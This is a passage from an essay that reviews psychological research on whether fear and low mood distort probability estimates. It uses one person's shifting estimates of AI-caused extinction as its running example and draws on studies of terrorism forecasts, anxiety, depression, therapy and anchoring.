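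A general rise like this can correct the overall level of someone's estimates but not their order. If a man wrongly thinks that floods kill more people than asthma, and fear raises both his figures by 40%, he will still rank floods above asthma. He has to learn something about floods or asthma to correct the order. Dread did not help the Basel students judge which of two cancers was deadlier.

People's calm estimates may be too low for some dangers and too high for others, so a general rise could make some estimates more accurate and others less.

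### Terrorism forecasts after September 11

The Americans surveyed in November 2001 put their own chance of being hurt by terrorists within a year at 20% on average, which was far too high. Vedantam (2003), in *More Afraid Than We Should Be*, quotes Lerner as saying that for this to be accurate, September 11 would have had to happen "every day and then some". Even that understates the error. The United States had about 285 million people, so 20% would have meant 57 million people hurt in a year. Attacks that hurt 10,000 people a day would have hurt 3.65 million in a year, or about 1.3% of the population.

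Everyone's estimates were too high, and the frightened respondents gave higher ones than the angry respondents, so their estimates were less accurate. Because the researchers assigned the emotions at random, this is the best evidence on accuracy that supports Ruth's friend.

But the angry people did better only because anger happened to push their estimates in the right direction. Baruch Fischhoff, who led the follow-up to the survey, warned in Medical News Today's *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005) that angry people may exaggerate the chance that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed. On a question where most people are too optimistic, the angry group would probably have done worse than the frightened group.

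Some of the overestimate may have come from people who answered 50% without making a real forecast. Fischhoff and colleagues report that 43.6% of people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center put their chance of being hurt at exactly 50%, compared with 19.9% of people farther away. Other research suggests that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know or don't want to think about the subject. The average estimates were 30.6% near New York and 19.7% elsewhere. Without the 50% answers, they would have been about 16% and 12%. Those figures are still much too high, but they are closer together, so a good part of the apparent panic near New York may have been people declining to guess.

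Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% may also just mean that they have no idea. Ruth's 80% is harder to explain this way.

People near New York gave higher estimates than people farther away but didn't report feeling more afraid, so fear doesn't explain that difference either. They may have expected terrorists to return to the same targets, which would be a belief about terrorists rather than an effect of mood.

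There was no major terrorist attack in the United States in the year after the survey, so the lower estimates proved more accurate. But Fischhoff and colleagues point out that this doesn't show who had reasoned better from the information available in November 2001. Suppose a careful analyst had correctly put the chance of another major attack within a year at 25%. There would still be a 75% chance of no attack, in which case someone who said 5% without thinking would score better than the analyst. Surveying 973 people doesn't solve this problem, because they were all making forecasts about the same country in the same year, so their forecasts were all tested against one outcome.

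That caution applies to the chance of another attack, but not to the estimates of personal danger. Even a second September 11 would have hurt only a tiny fraction of the population, so an estimate of 20% was far too high whether or not terrorists struck again.

People also had historical grounds for a lower estimate. According to an article from the Cato Institute, until 2001 international terrorism had killed far fewer Americans than lightning over any run of years. The September 11 attacks were a reason to doubt that the future would resemble the past, but they didn't justify expecting tens of millions of casualties.

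The same frightened respondents did much better when they forecast their own behaviour. Those outside the New York area gave, on average, a 52% chance that they would screen their mail for suspicious items and a 34% chance that they would travel less than usual. Fischhoff and colleagues consider these answers moderately defensible, because the anthrax letters and the disruption to air travel had already changed what people did.

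About two-thirds of the sample answered the questions again at the end of 2002. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) found that people's estimates had changed in ways that fitted the experiences they reported. People thought attacks less likely than they had a year before, but they didn't realise how much their estimates had changed, because they remembered the earlier ones as lower than they were. An intensive procedure to correct these memories failed.

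Emotion affected the memories as well as the forecasts. People the researchers had just frightened remembered being more pessimistic in 2001, and people they had just angered remembered being more optimistic. So if Ruth hadn't written down her 80%, she might now remember it as 60%, or as 90% if something had frightened her again that morning. No one can score a memory like "I was at 80% when I was panicking," and Fischhoff advises people to consult records instead.

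### Worries that did not come true

Ruth's friend might prefer evidence about people who are anxious in ordinary life. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), Lucas LaFreniere and Michelle Newman followed 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder, a condition in which people worry too much about many different things. For ten days, the participants wrote down their worries whenever prompted and reviewed them online each night. They also tracked how the worries turned out over 30 days.

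Of the worries they recorded, 91.4% did not come true. The most common result for an individual was that none did.

These figures alone don't prove that anxious people are bad forecasters. If someone gives each of a hundred worries a 9% chance and 91 of them don't come true, her estimates were accurate. A person whose worries never came true in that month may still have had good reason for them. If each worry had an 8.6% chance of coming true, someone who recorded ten unrelated worries would have about a 41% chance of seeing none come true.

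The better evidence is that the participants greatly overestimated how often their worries would come true. But people choose what to worry about, and this selection can make an unbiased forecaster look pessimistic.

Suppose a woman faces a hundred unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening. She gives fifty of them an 18% chance and the other fifty a 2% chance, so her guesses are right on average. She worries only about the first fifty. When a researcher checks her list of worries, about five of the fifty have come true, but she expected nine. She appears to overestimate danger because the fifty dangers she underestimated are not on the list.

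This probably doesn't explain the whole gap LaFreniere and Newman found, since they report that expectations were far above outcomes, but it may explain part of it. To find out how much, researchers would also have to ask participants about dangers they weren't worried about.

Worry can also lead people to prevent what they fear. A man who fears he will miss a deadline may work all weekend and meet it. His worry then counts as untrue, though he would have missed the deadline if he had relaxed. Fear does lead people to plan such precautions, according to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Ruth can't do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, but if many frightened people persuaded governments to act, their forecasts might turn out wrong for the same reason.

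Worriers sometimes wrongly credit worry with preventing what they feared. *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry* describes people with generalized anxiety disorder who believe that worrying about something makes it less likely to happen. Because feared outcomes are rare, a period of worry usually ends without one, which can strengthen the habit. Someone who worries daily about a plane crash may conclude after a year without one that the worrying worked.

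Keeping a record might break this pattern. The participants who had more untrue worries had fewer symptoms after the treatment and improved more during it. LaFreniere and Newman think seeing their expectations fail may have helped these participants. It's also possible that the people whose worries came true stayed anxious because they had more to be anxious about, such as an illness that got worse.

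All 29 participants had the disorder, so the study can't show whether calmer people would have forecast any better. It also covers worries that can be checked within 30 days, such as one about an argument at work. A worry about extinction by 2050 could look unfounded at every monthly check for years and still come true.

### Whether sad people see more clearly

People who defend Ruth's 80% might cite the idea that unhappy people are "sadder but wiser". It goes back to a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn't mean you're more realistic*. College students pressed a button, watched whether a light came on, and estimated how much control they had over it. The depressed students judged their control more accurately than the others, who overestimated it.

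This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a light comes on three times in four whether or not you press a button. You have no control over it, but it feels as if you do because the light follows most of your presses. Psychologists called the depressed students' apparent advantage depressive realism and attributed it to depressed people lacking the optimism that misleads others.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to replicate the depressive realism effect and concluded that it isn't robust. Moore said "the evidence just isn't there to sustain it".

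Even if the result had held up, it would have only weakly supported Ruth's 80%. A person who always feels powerless will be right about a light she can't control but wrong about one she can, so researchers have to test depressed people on both to show that they judge control better. Estimating your control over a light is also quite different from forecasting an event.

Severity could matter too. *Losing the rose tinted glasses* notes that researchers have reported relatively unbiased views of the future in moderately depressed people, while severely depressed people often have negative biases. If people in good spirits overestimate their chances of something good by 10 points, a mild depression that lowers their estimates by 10 points would make them accurate, and a severe one that lowers them by 30 would make them 20 points too pessimistic. The mild depression improves accuracy here only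 because it offsets the usual optimism. On a question that cheerful people already judge accurately, it would make estimates 10 points too pessimistic.

### Forecasts of everyday events

Several studies have tested how accurately unhappy people forecast events. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006), in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, recruited 153 people online whose symptoms of depression ranged widely. Participants estimated the probability of 40 events over the next 30 days, and afterwards reported which had happened. People with more symptoms made forecasts that were more biased toward pessimism. *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), a thesis from Ohio State University, found the same association.

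This is a fairer test than a diary of worries because all the participants judged the same list of events, so they couldn't leave out the dangers they had dismissed.

*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger 2026 study by Joseph Maffly-Kipp, Daniel Strunk and two colleagues, who surveyed 372 adults with either very few symptoms of depression or a great many. The list again had 40 events, half of them pleasant, such as receiving a gift, and half unpleasant, such as getting a headache. Participants estimated the chance of each event in the coming month and reported whether it had happened in the past month. They repeated the survey one and two months later, so the researchers could check two rounds of forecasts.

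People with many symptoms underestimated how likely good events were, while people with few symptoms overestimated it. This doesn't fit the idea that people judge the world accurately once they feel better. If Ruth had been in low spirits during her bad week and in high spirits a month later, both of her estimates could have been wrong, in opposite directions.

The results for unpleasant events are closer to Ruth's question but less helpful to her friend. People with more symptoms forecast these events less accurately, but their guesses were further off in both directions rather than consistently too high. If that also applied to Ruth, we should have less confidence in her 80% estimate, but we couldn't tell whether the right number was lower or higher.

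The more depressed people also learned from experience unevenly. When a good event happened, they readily raised their estimate for the following month, but by the third survey they had often lowered it again. When they changed an estimate for a bad event, they tended to keep the new one. Their errors about bad events might therefore last longer than their errors about good ones.

The study relies on people's own reports of what happened to them. A depressed person may forget a pleasant trip, or may not count a small present as a gift. More good things would then have happened than the person reported, and the pessimism would look smaller than it was. People might instead report too many bad events, because someone who feels miserable may remember every headache.

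It's also unclear how much of this applies to anxiety. In *Depression, Generalized Anxiety Disorder, and Certainty in Pessimistic Predictions about the Future* (2007), 65 undergraduates predicted whether various good and bad events would happen to them. Students with more symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety expected more bad events, but only those with more depressive symptoms tended to predict that good events wouldn't happen. So the 2026 study's clearest result, pessimism about good events, is the one least likely to hold for anxious people.

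### Anxious people and known dangers

Anxious people did better on one measure in *To risk or not to risk*, an experiment by Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues that tested how well people match their precautions to the size of a danger. The researchers screened 1,134 students at the University of Western Australia for trait anxiety and tested 76 from the top and bottom thirds. The more anxious students also felt more anxious on the day, averaging 44.5 for state anxiety against 27.2 for the others.

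The danger was a burst of loud noise through headphones. In each round, the shade of one coloured rectangle showed how likely the noise was, from 20% to 100%, and the shade of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. Participants could spend a virtual coin to cancel the noise, but then had no coin for the next two rounds, so it made sense to save it for noises that were both likely and loud.

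Both groups did this, and the anxious students did it slightly better. When likelihood and loudness each went up a step, the combination added 3.5 percentage points to the anxious students' chance of spending the coin and 2.5 points to the others', on top of the separate effects of the two steps. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.89 points, with a 95% range from −0.12 to 1.89, so the advantage is small and may not exist.

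The anxious students also responded more strongly to loudness, but no more strongly to likelihood. This could matter for fear of AI, because extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be. If an anxious person gave extinction a high probability to express how much it mattered to her, her estimate would reflect severity when it should reflect only likelihood.

In some rounds, a scrambled rectangle hid how likely or how loud the noise would be. The researchers found no sign that anxious students treated these unknown dangers as worse than other students did. This is weak evidence against the idea that anxious people assume the worst whenever they lack information.

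But the rectangles showed participants in this experiment the risk, so they only had to decide what to do about it, whereas Ruth had to estimate the probability herself from articles that disagreed. The threat in the experiment was also a burst of noise, which is much less frightening than the end of the world. Notebaert and colleagues warn that the advantage might disappear or reverse in people with an anxiety disorder.

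### How many events a fair test needs

None of these studies fully tests whether fear makes forecasts less accurate. The terrorism survey assigned emotions at random but covered only one year. The depression studies covered many events but did not assign depression at random, and depressed people may lead less predictable lives.

The number of events needed depends on how large the effect of fear is. Fear made the forecaster whose estimates rose from 5% to 8.7% more accurate, because the true frequency was 10%. But nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and each time it doesn't, her calm estimate would have scored better. She would need about 360 separate events before the expected advantage of her frightened estimates was twice as large as the typical effect of chance.

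Larger errors show up much sooner. Suppose that in bad weeks someone regularly gives an 80% chance to events that happen 20% of the time, and that she would have said 20% if calm. By the same standard, seven or eight events would be enough to detect the error. If Ruth's fear usually shifted her estimates by as much as the gap between her two numbers, she could find out by using her bad days to write down forecasts about her ordinary life, such as whether the landlord will raise the rent, the scan will find something, or her sister will stop speaking to her.

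## What happens to estimates when people calm down

Ruth could learn how bad days affect her judgment by scoring her everyday forecasts, but she wouldn't learn what happened in the month when her fear faded and her estimate fell to 20%. Her friend assumes that estimates fall as people calm down, and that they become more accurate as they fall. Researchers have fairly good evidence for the first assumption and almost none for the second.

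### Before and after an exam

Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, studied 57 Oxford undergraduates, 31 of whom had major exams coming up. The students rated how likely 48 events were, first a month before the exams and again the day before. Some events concerned exams, such as getting an unusually hard paper, and others didn't, such as accidentally damaging a friend's tape recorder. Twenty of the exam students answered again a week after the exams, before they knew their results.

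The 20 students' average state anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from 37.6 to 50.5 and then fell to 35.2. Their ratings of bad events rose and fell with it, and the researchers found no sign that this effect was limited to exam events. Ratings of good events hardly changed.

This supports the friend's first assumption. Nobody had argued with the students about their estimates, and finishing an exam gave them no information about tape recorders. The questions about exams are harder to interpret. A week later the students had seen the papers, and "your next exam" meant a different exam, so they had good reasons to change some of their answers.

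The evidence is also thin. In the full group of 31, the rise before the exams was statistically significant only when compared with the students who had no exams. The fall afterwards was measured in 20 people. Butler and Mathews also didn't compare anyone's ratings with their exam results, so a student who expected to fail may have been more accurate the night before the exams than a week later.

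In an earlier study, from 1983, the same researchers found that anxious and depressed people rated bad events as more likely than other people did. That study compared different people at one time, so it can't show what happens when someone calms down.

### What therapy does to estimates

Psychologists have more often measured people's probability estimates before and after treatment for anxiety, especially in people with social phobia, an intense fear of other people's judgment. In *Cognitive Biases in Generalized Social Phobia*, Foa, Franklin and colleagues (1996) assessed patients before and after cognitive behavioural therapy, 14 weeks apart. The patients exaggerated social dangers before treatment and did so less afterwards. But their improvement depended on thinking that an embarrassment would be less terrible, not on thinking it less likely.

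McManus, Clark and Hackmann (2000) found instead that changes in how terrible an event seemed explained nothing further once they had accounted for changes in how likely it seemed. Their patients had received cognitive therapy, a drug or a placebo. Overestimates fell in patients who improved on the drug as well as in those who improved in therapy.

The drug result seems to support Ruth's friend, because a pill gives people no new arguments. However, a man whose medication makes parties bearable may go to more of them and find that people are kinder than he expected. What he saw there would then lower his estimate, and the drug would only have helped him see it.

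Smits, Rosenfield and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Social Anxiety Reduction*, studied whether fear or the estimate changes first. They treated 53 people with social phobia by having them each give fifteen short speeches to a small audience, in three sessions within a week. Before each speech, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of ten mishaps was, such as trembling, going blank or being ridiculed. Afterwards they rated the worst fear they had felt.

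Between the start of the first session and the start of the third, the average probability rating fell by about 29 points and average fear fell by about 25. When a probability rating was 10 points lower, fear in the speech that followed was about 2.6 points lower on average. When fear during a speech was 10 points lower, the probability rating before the next speech was about 1.9 points lower on average. So Ruth's calm and her lower estimate may each have contributed to the other.

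The study had no untreated group, so some of the fall may have come from the passing of time or from answering the same questions fifteen times. It's also unclear how much of the fall corrected an error. Fear makes people tremble and blush, so someone whose fear fades really is less likely to do either, and her new estimate can be right without the old one having been wrong. This doesn't apply to estimates of AI catastrophe, because a person's fear doesn't change what AI will do.

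The speeches also gave people evidence. Someone who has given fourteen speeches without anyone laughing has good reason to expect no laughter at the fifteenth. Ruth can't test her fear of extinction this way.

Therapists often give their patients evidence more directly. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, a review of treatments for fear, gives the example of someone who overestimates the danger of flying after news of a crash. Thinking about the vast number of planes that land safely can reduce the fear. That would be a good argument for a calm person too, so if a patient lowers their estimate after hearing it, we can't tell how far the estimate would have fallen through calm alone.

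Some techniques are meant to lower people's estimates of how likely a feared event is. Gangemi, Gragnani and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing probability overestimation of threatening events*, tested three of them on 319 healthy people. In one, called cumulative probability, you list the steps that must all happen for the feared event to occur, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. If Ruth lists five steps between today and extinction and gives each a 70% chance, she gets about 17%. If she gives each step 95%, she gets about 77%.

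Either answer could be right. Ruth should judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. This is easy to forget, and it may make a step much more likely than it would seem alone. Therapists use the exercise with clients who overestimate a danger. A therapist can be confident that a man is overestimating if he thinks one dropped cigarette will probably burn his house down. Nobody can be equally confident that Ruth overestimated, because that is what she is trying to find out.

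Therapy seems to reduce exaggerated judgments of threat much more than waiting does in people with anxiety disorders. *Does cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders improve threat reappraisal?* (2021) combined 19 randomised trials with 1,594 people. Cognitive behavioural therapy reduced these judgments by 1.08 standard deviations more than a waiting list did, but by only 0.37 more than other treatments. Patients on a waiting list mostly stay anxious, though, so we can't learn from them how estimates change when a bad week ends. The advantage of therapy was smallest, at 0.35, for generalized anxiety disorder.

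Researchers have rarely tested whether changes in how people judge threats cause their anxiety to ease. *Threat Reappraisal as a Mediator of Symptom Change in Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment* (2012) reviewed 25 studies of adults with anxiety disorders. Only seven had tested this, and six of those found that such changes did ease anxiety. Estimates can also fall while anxiety stays about the same. In *Low-intensity mindfulness and cognitive–behavioral therapy for social anxiety*, a pilot trial, treated people came to think social mishaps less likely than untreated people did, but the groups did not clearly differ on the main measure of social anxiety.

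A lower estimate isn't always more accurate. Foa (2006) points out that people are critical, and that someone with social anxiety has a high chance of being criticised. She thinks such patients mainly overestimate how much criticism matters. Suppose colleagues will criticise 60% of a woman's presentations. If therapy lowers her estimate from 70% to 30%, she will feel better, but her estimate will be less accurate. She would do better to keep her estimate near 60% and mind the criticism less.

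### Calming down without new arguments

To learn how calm alone affects estimates, researchers need to reduce people's fear without discussing whether the danger is real. One method is reappraisal, in which people change how they think about what upsets them. *A systematic review of brief respiratory, embodiment, cognitive, and mindfulness interventions* found that a single short session left people about 0.69 standard deviations less anxious than a control group. In one of the studies, people who heard a 16-minute recording stayed about as anxious as before while the control group became more anxious, so the method prevented a rise in anxiety rather than calming people who were already frightened.

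Distancing is a form of reappraisal in which people look at an upsetting event as if from far away. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021) reports an experiment with 643 people in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants thought of something about the pandemic that frightened or angered them. Half described their feelings as though it were happening right then, and half imagined their lives ten years later. Everyone then rated how likely five events were to happen to them, such as failing to find a job for six months or marrying someone wealthy.

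Among people who had thought of something frightening, those who stepped back reported much less fear than the others, 3.2 against 5.3 on a seven-point scale. They were only slightly more optimistic, at 3.46 against 3.13 on another seven-point scale. The difference was 1.18 standard deviations for fear and 0.25 for optimism. If doom estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would be 5 points, whereas Ruth's estimate fell by 60.

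Even this small effect is uncertain. The five ratings agreed poorly with one another. The study also had no neutral group, so the people who stepped back may have become more optimistic than usual, or the others more pessimistic. The researchers had expected distancing to affect frightened and angry people differently, but they found no clear difference. Distancing also did not clearly affect a second measure, a choice between a safe and a risky plan for saving jobs.

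Distancing may also be a poor way to judge the risk of extinction. If Ruth pictures what she will be doing in ten years, she pictures a world in which AI hasn't killed her. Butler and Mathews cite experiments in which people thought an event was more likely after imagining it happening to them. Picturing her future could therefore lower Ruth's estimate without giving her any evidence that she will be alive to see it.

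A third method is to work out where a feeling came from. Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested whether this keeps unrelated anxiety from affecting people's decisions. They first measured how well people understood the causes of emotions. In one experiment, 108 students had a minute to prepare either a speech, which they expected to give on camera, or a shopping list. The students then chose between $1 and a one-in-ten chance of $10.

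Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Yip's business school, reports that among the students preparing a speech, 16.7% of those who understood emotions poorly took the gamble, compared with 48.3% of those who understood them well. The difference was much smaller among the students writing shopping lists.

The second experiment offered 132 people information about a flu vaccination clinic, and the researchers counted turning it down as taking a risk. Among people preparing a speech, 7.3% of those with poor understanding turned it down, compared with 65.9% of those with good understanding. When the researchers added a sentence saying that preparing a speech makes people worried, the gap almost closed, to 46% and 49.8%.

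Both experiments measured risk taking, so they don't show that a similar sentence about lost sleep would fix Ruth's estimate. In the first, the students knew that the chance of winning was one in ten, so fear could not distort their estimate of it. In the second, anxious people may have thought flu was more likely, or may just have wanted to be careful. The second experiment also divided 132 people into four groups of about 33, which is very few for comparing people with good and poor understanding within each group. It repeated the pattern of the first, but no other team seems to have directly replicated the work.

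Later research makes the pattern more doubtful. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,000 people. Film clips successfully made some participants calm and others afraid, happy, sad or angry, but had no detectable effect on the risks they took with real money. Masters et al. did find that emotions carried over into decisions about risk, but only in men. If fear doesn't usually change such choices, people have little to gain from understanding it or calming down, at least when deciding whether to gamble.

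Gasper and Clore's *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* is closer to Ruth's question because its experiments measured estimates of risk. Tracing anxiety to an irrelevant source lowered those estimates only among people low in trait anxiety, and the researchers suggest this is because the method works only when a feeling is out of character. If Ruth is usually easy-going, noticing that she has slept for only three hours may be enough to make her discount her dread. If she is often anxious, the dread will feel like her ordinary view of the world, and she may go on trusting it. In either case, the method doesn't apply to fear that came from arguments about AI.

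### When the number outlasts the fear

A person can also calm down and keep an estimate they made while afraid. Suppose that Ruth's colleague Owen also had a bad week last year and told everyone that the chance of catastrophe was 60%. He now sleeps well, still says 60%, and takes this as proof that fear didn't affect his estimate. But he may just be repeating the answer he remembers, without having estimated the chance again.

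A mood seems to affect people's judgments for longer if they made those judgments while in the mood. *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (Andrade and Ariely, 2009) describes a study in which people in a good or bad mood learned about a political candidate, knowing that they would have to evaluate him. The mood still affected their opinions a week later. In experiments by Pocheptsova and Novemsky, incidental emotion had a lasting effect only when people had to evaluate something right after the researchers changed their mood.

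This suggests that it matters whether Owen settled on a number in his bad week. If he had only felt frightened and read a lot, he would have had to work out an estimate when someone first asked for one, perhaps after he had calmed down. Because he had already chosen 60%, he could recall that number instead.

Andrade and Ariely think people also draw conclusions about themselves from what they did while emotional. They showed 110 students a video that made them angry or happy. Each student then received an unfair offer from another player to split some money, and could accept it or reject it, which left both players with nothing. After a neutral task had given the emotion time to fade, the students made offers of their own.

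Andrade and Ariely predicted that the students who had been angry would make fairer offers, even though angry people are usually less generous. They expected these students to have turned down the unfair offer and concluded that they cared about fairness. They report that the emotion did influence decisions after it had passed. Owen may similarly have concluded from his 60% estimate that he is someone who takes AI seriously, and he may now feel that a lower number would be out of character. The comparison is loose, since the students were making offers of money after anger or happiness, and Owen was estimating a probability after fear.

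Even if Owen tries to start afresh, his old number may influence the new one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hayakawa and Marian (2022), in *Communicating risk*, describe Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, in which people spun a wheel to get a random number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Their estimates moved towards the number on the wheel. Anchoring can happen even when people know that a number is irrelevant, and Owen has more reason to take his old estimate seriously than a number from a wheel.

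Anchoring would affect Ruth too, although her number fell. Suppose the memory of her 80% pulls any new estimate a tenth of the way towards it. In that case, her calm estimate would have been about 13% instead of 20% if she had never written down the 80%, so the bad week is still raising it.

Calming down also doesn't remove another possible source of error, which is that people may judge an outcome more likely because it is bad. Hayakawa and Marian gave 80 people medical scenarios and asked how bad and how likely the possible effects of an illness or treatment were. People judged effects more likely when they thought them worse, whether or not they had been told the actual probability. Someone who no longer feels afraid can still think extinction is as bad as anything could be. If its badness was raising their estimate, it may continue to do so after they calm down.

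### The missing study

No one seems to have followed the same people from acute distress to calm and checked their estimates from both times against what happened. Butler and Mathews came closest, with students whose anxiety rose and fell within about five weeks, but they did not collect probabilities and check them against events. Without such a study, nobody can say whether estimates usually become more accurate when fear fades.

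To run the test, researchers would recruit people during a bad week and ask them to estimate the probabilities of many events whose outcomes will be known within a few months. The list should include good events as well as bad ones, in case calm makes people too optimistic. It should leave out events that depend on the person's own mood, such as sleeping badly or trembling during a speech.

Each person would answer half of the questions while distressed and the other half once calm, with the order of the halves chosen at random. Nobody could then repeat or anchor on an earlier answer. With enough people, each question would have answers from both distressed and calm forecasters, so the researchers could compare their errors on the same events.

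The calm answers would come later, however, when people had seen more news. The researchers could instead choose half of the distressed people at random, calm them with a method that doesn't mention the events, such as slow breathing, and question everyone that same evening, so that both groups had the same information. People who join a study at their worst also tend to be less extreme the next time they're measured, with or without treatment. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit that change to the treatment, but comparing the two randomly chosen groups would avoid this error.

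Ruth's month was very different from an evening of slow breathing. She slept, saw friends, went back to work and perhaps read some replies to the articles that had frightened her. So the researchers should also follow some people as they recover in their own time, and record what they read and who they talk to. If these people's estimates improved and the breathing group's didn't, the improvement probably came from what they learned while recovering.

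## Whether the findings carry over to AI catastrophe

Even a study that followed people from distress to calm would score their forecasts of ordinary events, such as rent rises and job offers. Ruth would still have to decide how far the results applied to extinction by AI, which differs from those events in five ways. It has never happened, it would happen to everyone or to nobody, and it is about as bad as an outcome can be. People judge how likely it is by assessing arguments, and thinking about it is itself frightening. Some of these differences should make mood matter more than it does in the laboratory, and others less.

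### No past cases to go by

People usually judge risks using experience, emotion or imagination. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, point out that extinction is unprecedented and abstract, so experience is little help. That should give mood more influence. The Basel students relied on dread when they could remember no deaths from either cancer, and fear is more strongly associated with pessimism for ambiguous events, at least under one way of classifying them.

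Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans to estimate the chance that humans will go extinct this century from any cause. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 20.1%, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. In a second group of 251, the median was the same and the standard deviation was about 21 points. The researchers didn't report how anxious anyone was, but the standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the difference fear would make. If fear correlates with these estimates as it does with other judgments of likelihood (0.17 on average, according to Wake and colleagues), a frightened group would average 7 to 9 points higher than a calm group of the same size.

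Some of that gap could appear even if fear only made people's answers more erratic, because an estimate of 5% can fall by at most 5 points but rise by as many as 95. Suppose a group of calm people all say 5%, and fear then moves half of them to 1% and the other half to 25%. Their average rises to 13%, though as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

### The same outcome for everyone

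Most of the studies asked people about their own risk of misfortune, and people can believe they are safer than others. The Americans surveyed in November 2001, for example, thought terrorists were much more likely to hurt the average American than to hurt them. Ruth can't consistently believe this about extinction, because if everyone dies, she dies too. So if fear raises estimates partly by weakening people's belief that they are safer than others, that part of its effect should disappear when they estimate the risk of extinction.

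This probably weakens the effect of mood only a little, because Johnson and Tversky's sad stories raised readers' estimates of deaths in the whole population, not of their own risk.

A danger that everyone shares can also frighten many people at once. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post led millions of people to discover that leading AI researchers debate the odds of catastrophe and put them at 10%, 20% or more. A man worried about burglars can ask a neighbour who isn't worried. But if Ruth had asked five friends for their estimates during the panic, and all five had just read the same post, their agreement would have been little better evidence than one person's estimate. Psychologists usually frighten their participants separately, so their experiments don't capture the effect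 of a shared fright.

### How bad extinction would be

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether people think an outcome is more likely because it is worse. Participants saw the probability of an event in a clear, objective form, but they still judged a controllable event more likely when its outcome was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral.

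Harris and colleagues explain the result by some mistakes being more harmful than others, not by badness distorting people's beliefs. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that a dam will fail is between 0% and 20%, with every figure in that range equally plausible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, she should say 10%. If each point of underestimation does nine times as much harm as each point of overestimation, she should say 18%, because that leaves only a one in ten chance that the true figure is higher.

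Calming the engineer down wouldn't change her answer. So the badness of extinction explains the difference between Ruth's two estimates only if, in the bad week, extinction seemed worse to her or she worried more about underestimating the risk.

An estimate that errs on the high side is also useful only to someone who can act on it. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI has more use for one than Ruth does, because she can do very little about the danger. Such an estimate can also mislead people who take it for a plain forecast. If the engineer's 18% already includes a safety margin and the minister in charge of dams adds his own, they have allowed for the same uncertainty twice.

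Severity may push some people's estimates down instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they play down or dismiss messages such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, existential risk mobilised people least, and risks to jobs and children mobilised them most. But a message can fail to mobilise people who believe it. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, and that they can't stop it, may see no point in writing to their member of parliament.

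### An argument to assess

People can estimate how many die in floods without an argument, but nearly everything Ruth knows about AI catastrophe comes from arguments. If she assesses them carefully, her mood should affect her estimate less than it would affect a guess.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how much an hour of argument changed people's estimates of the risk from AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that advanced AI will kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely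 unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though most people (61%) didn't change theirs. Estimates changed most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points, and none of these people lowered theirs. Among people who had heard a great deal, the average change was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs.

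Ruth was a newcomer too, so an hour like this might have raised her estimate by more than the average effect of fear in laboratory studies. She read for a week without anyone to give her the counterarguments. This makes it easier to believe that reading caused most of her rise to 80%, although a second hour of the same arguments would presumably raise her estimate less than the first.

But Kestin and Soares didn't measure anyone's mood, and a talk about everyone dying can be frightening, so fear may have caused part of the rise. The experts heard the same talk without raising their estimates, which could mean they already knew the replies or the subject no longer scared them. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number afterwards, even anonymously. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

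Knowledge also seems to matter among people who build AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about safety may have worried the others, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. The paper notes that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. That difference is much larger than any effect of mood that psychologists have measured.

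Mood can also affect more of the judgments behind an estimate when the estimate rests on an argument with several steps. A student who compares two cancers makes one judgment, but Ruth had to judge whether AI will become far more capable than people, whether it will have harmful goals, whether anyone will notice in time, and several other things. In the therapists' exercise of multiplying five steps, increasing each step from 70% to 95% raised the answer from about 17% to about 77%. No one has tested whether fear affects every step of an argument like this, but if it did, fairly modest changes could together account for all of Ruth's 60 points.

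### Articles that frighten people about AI

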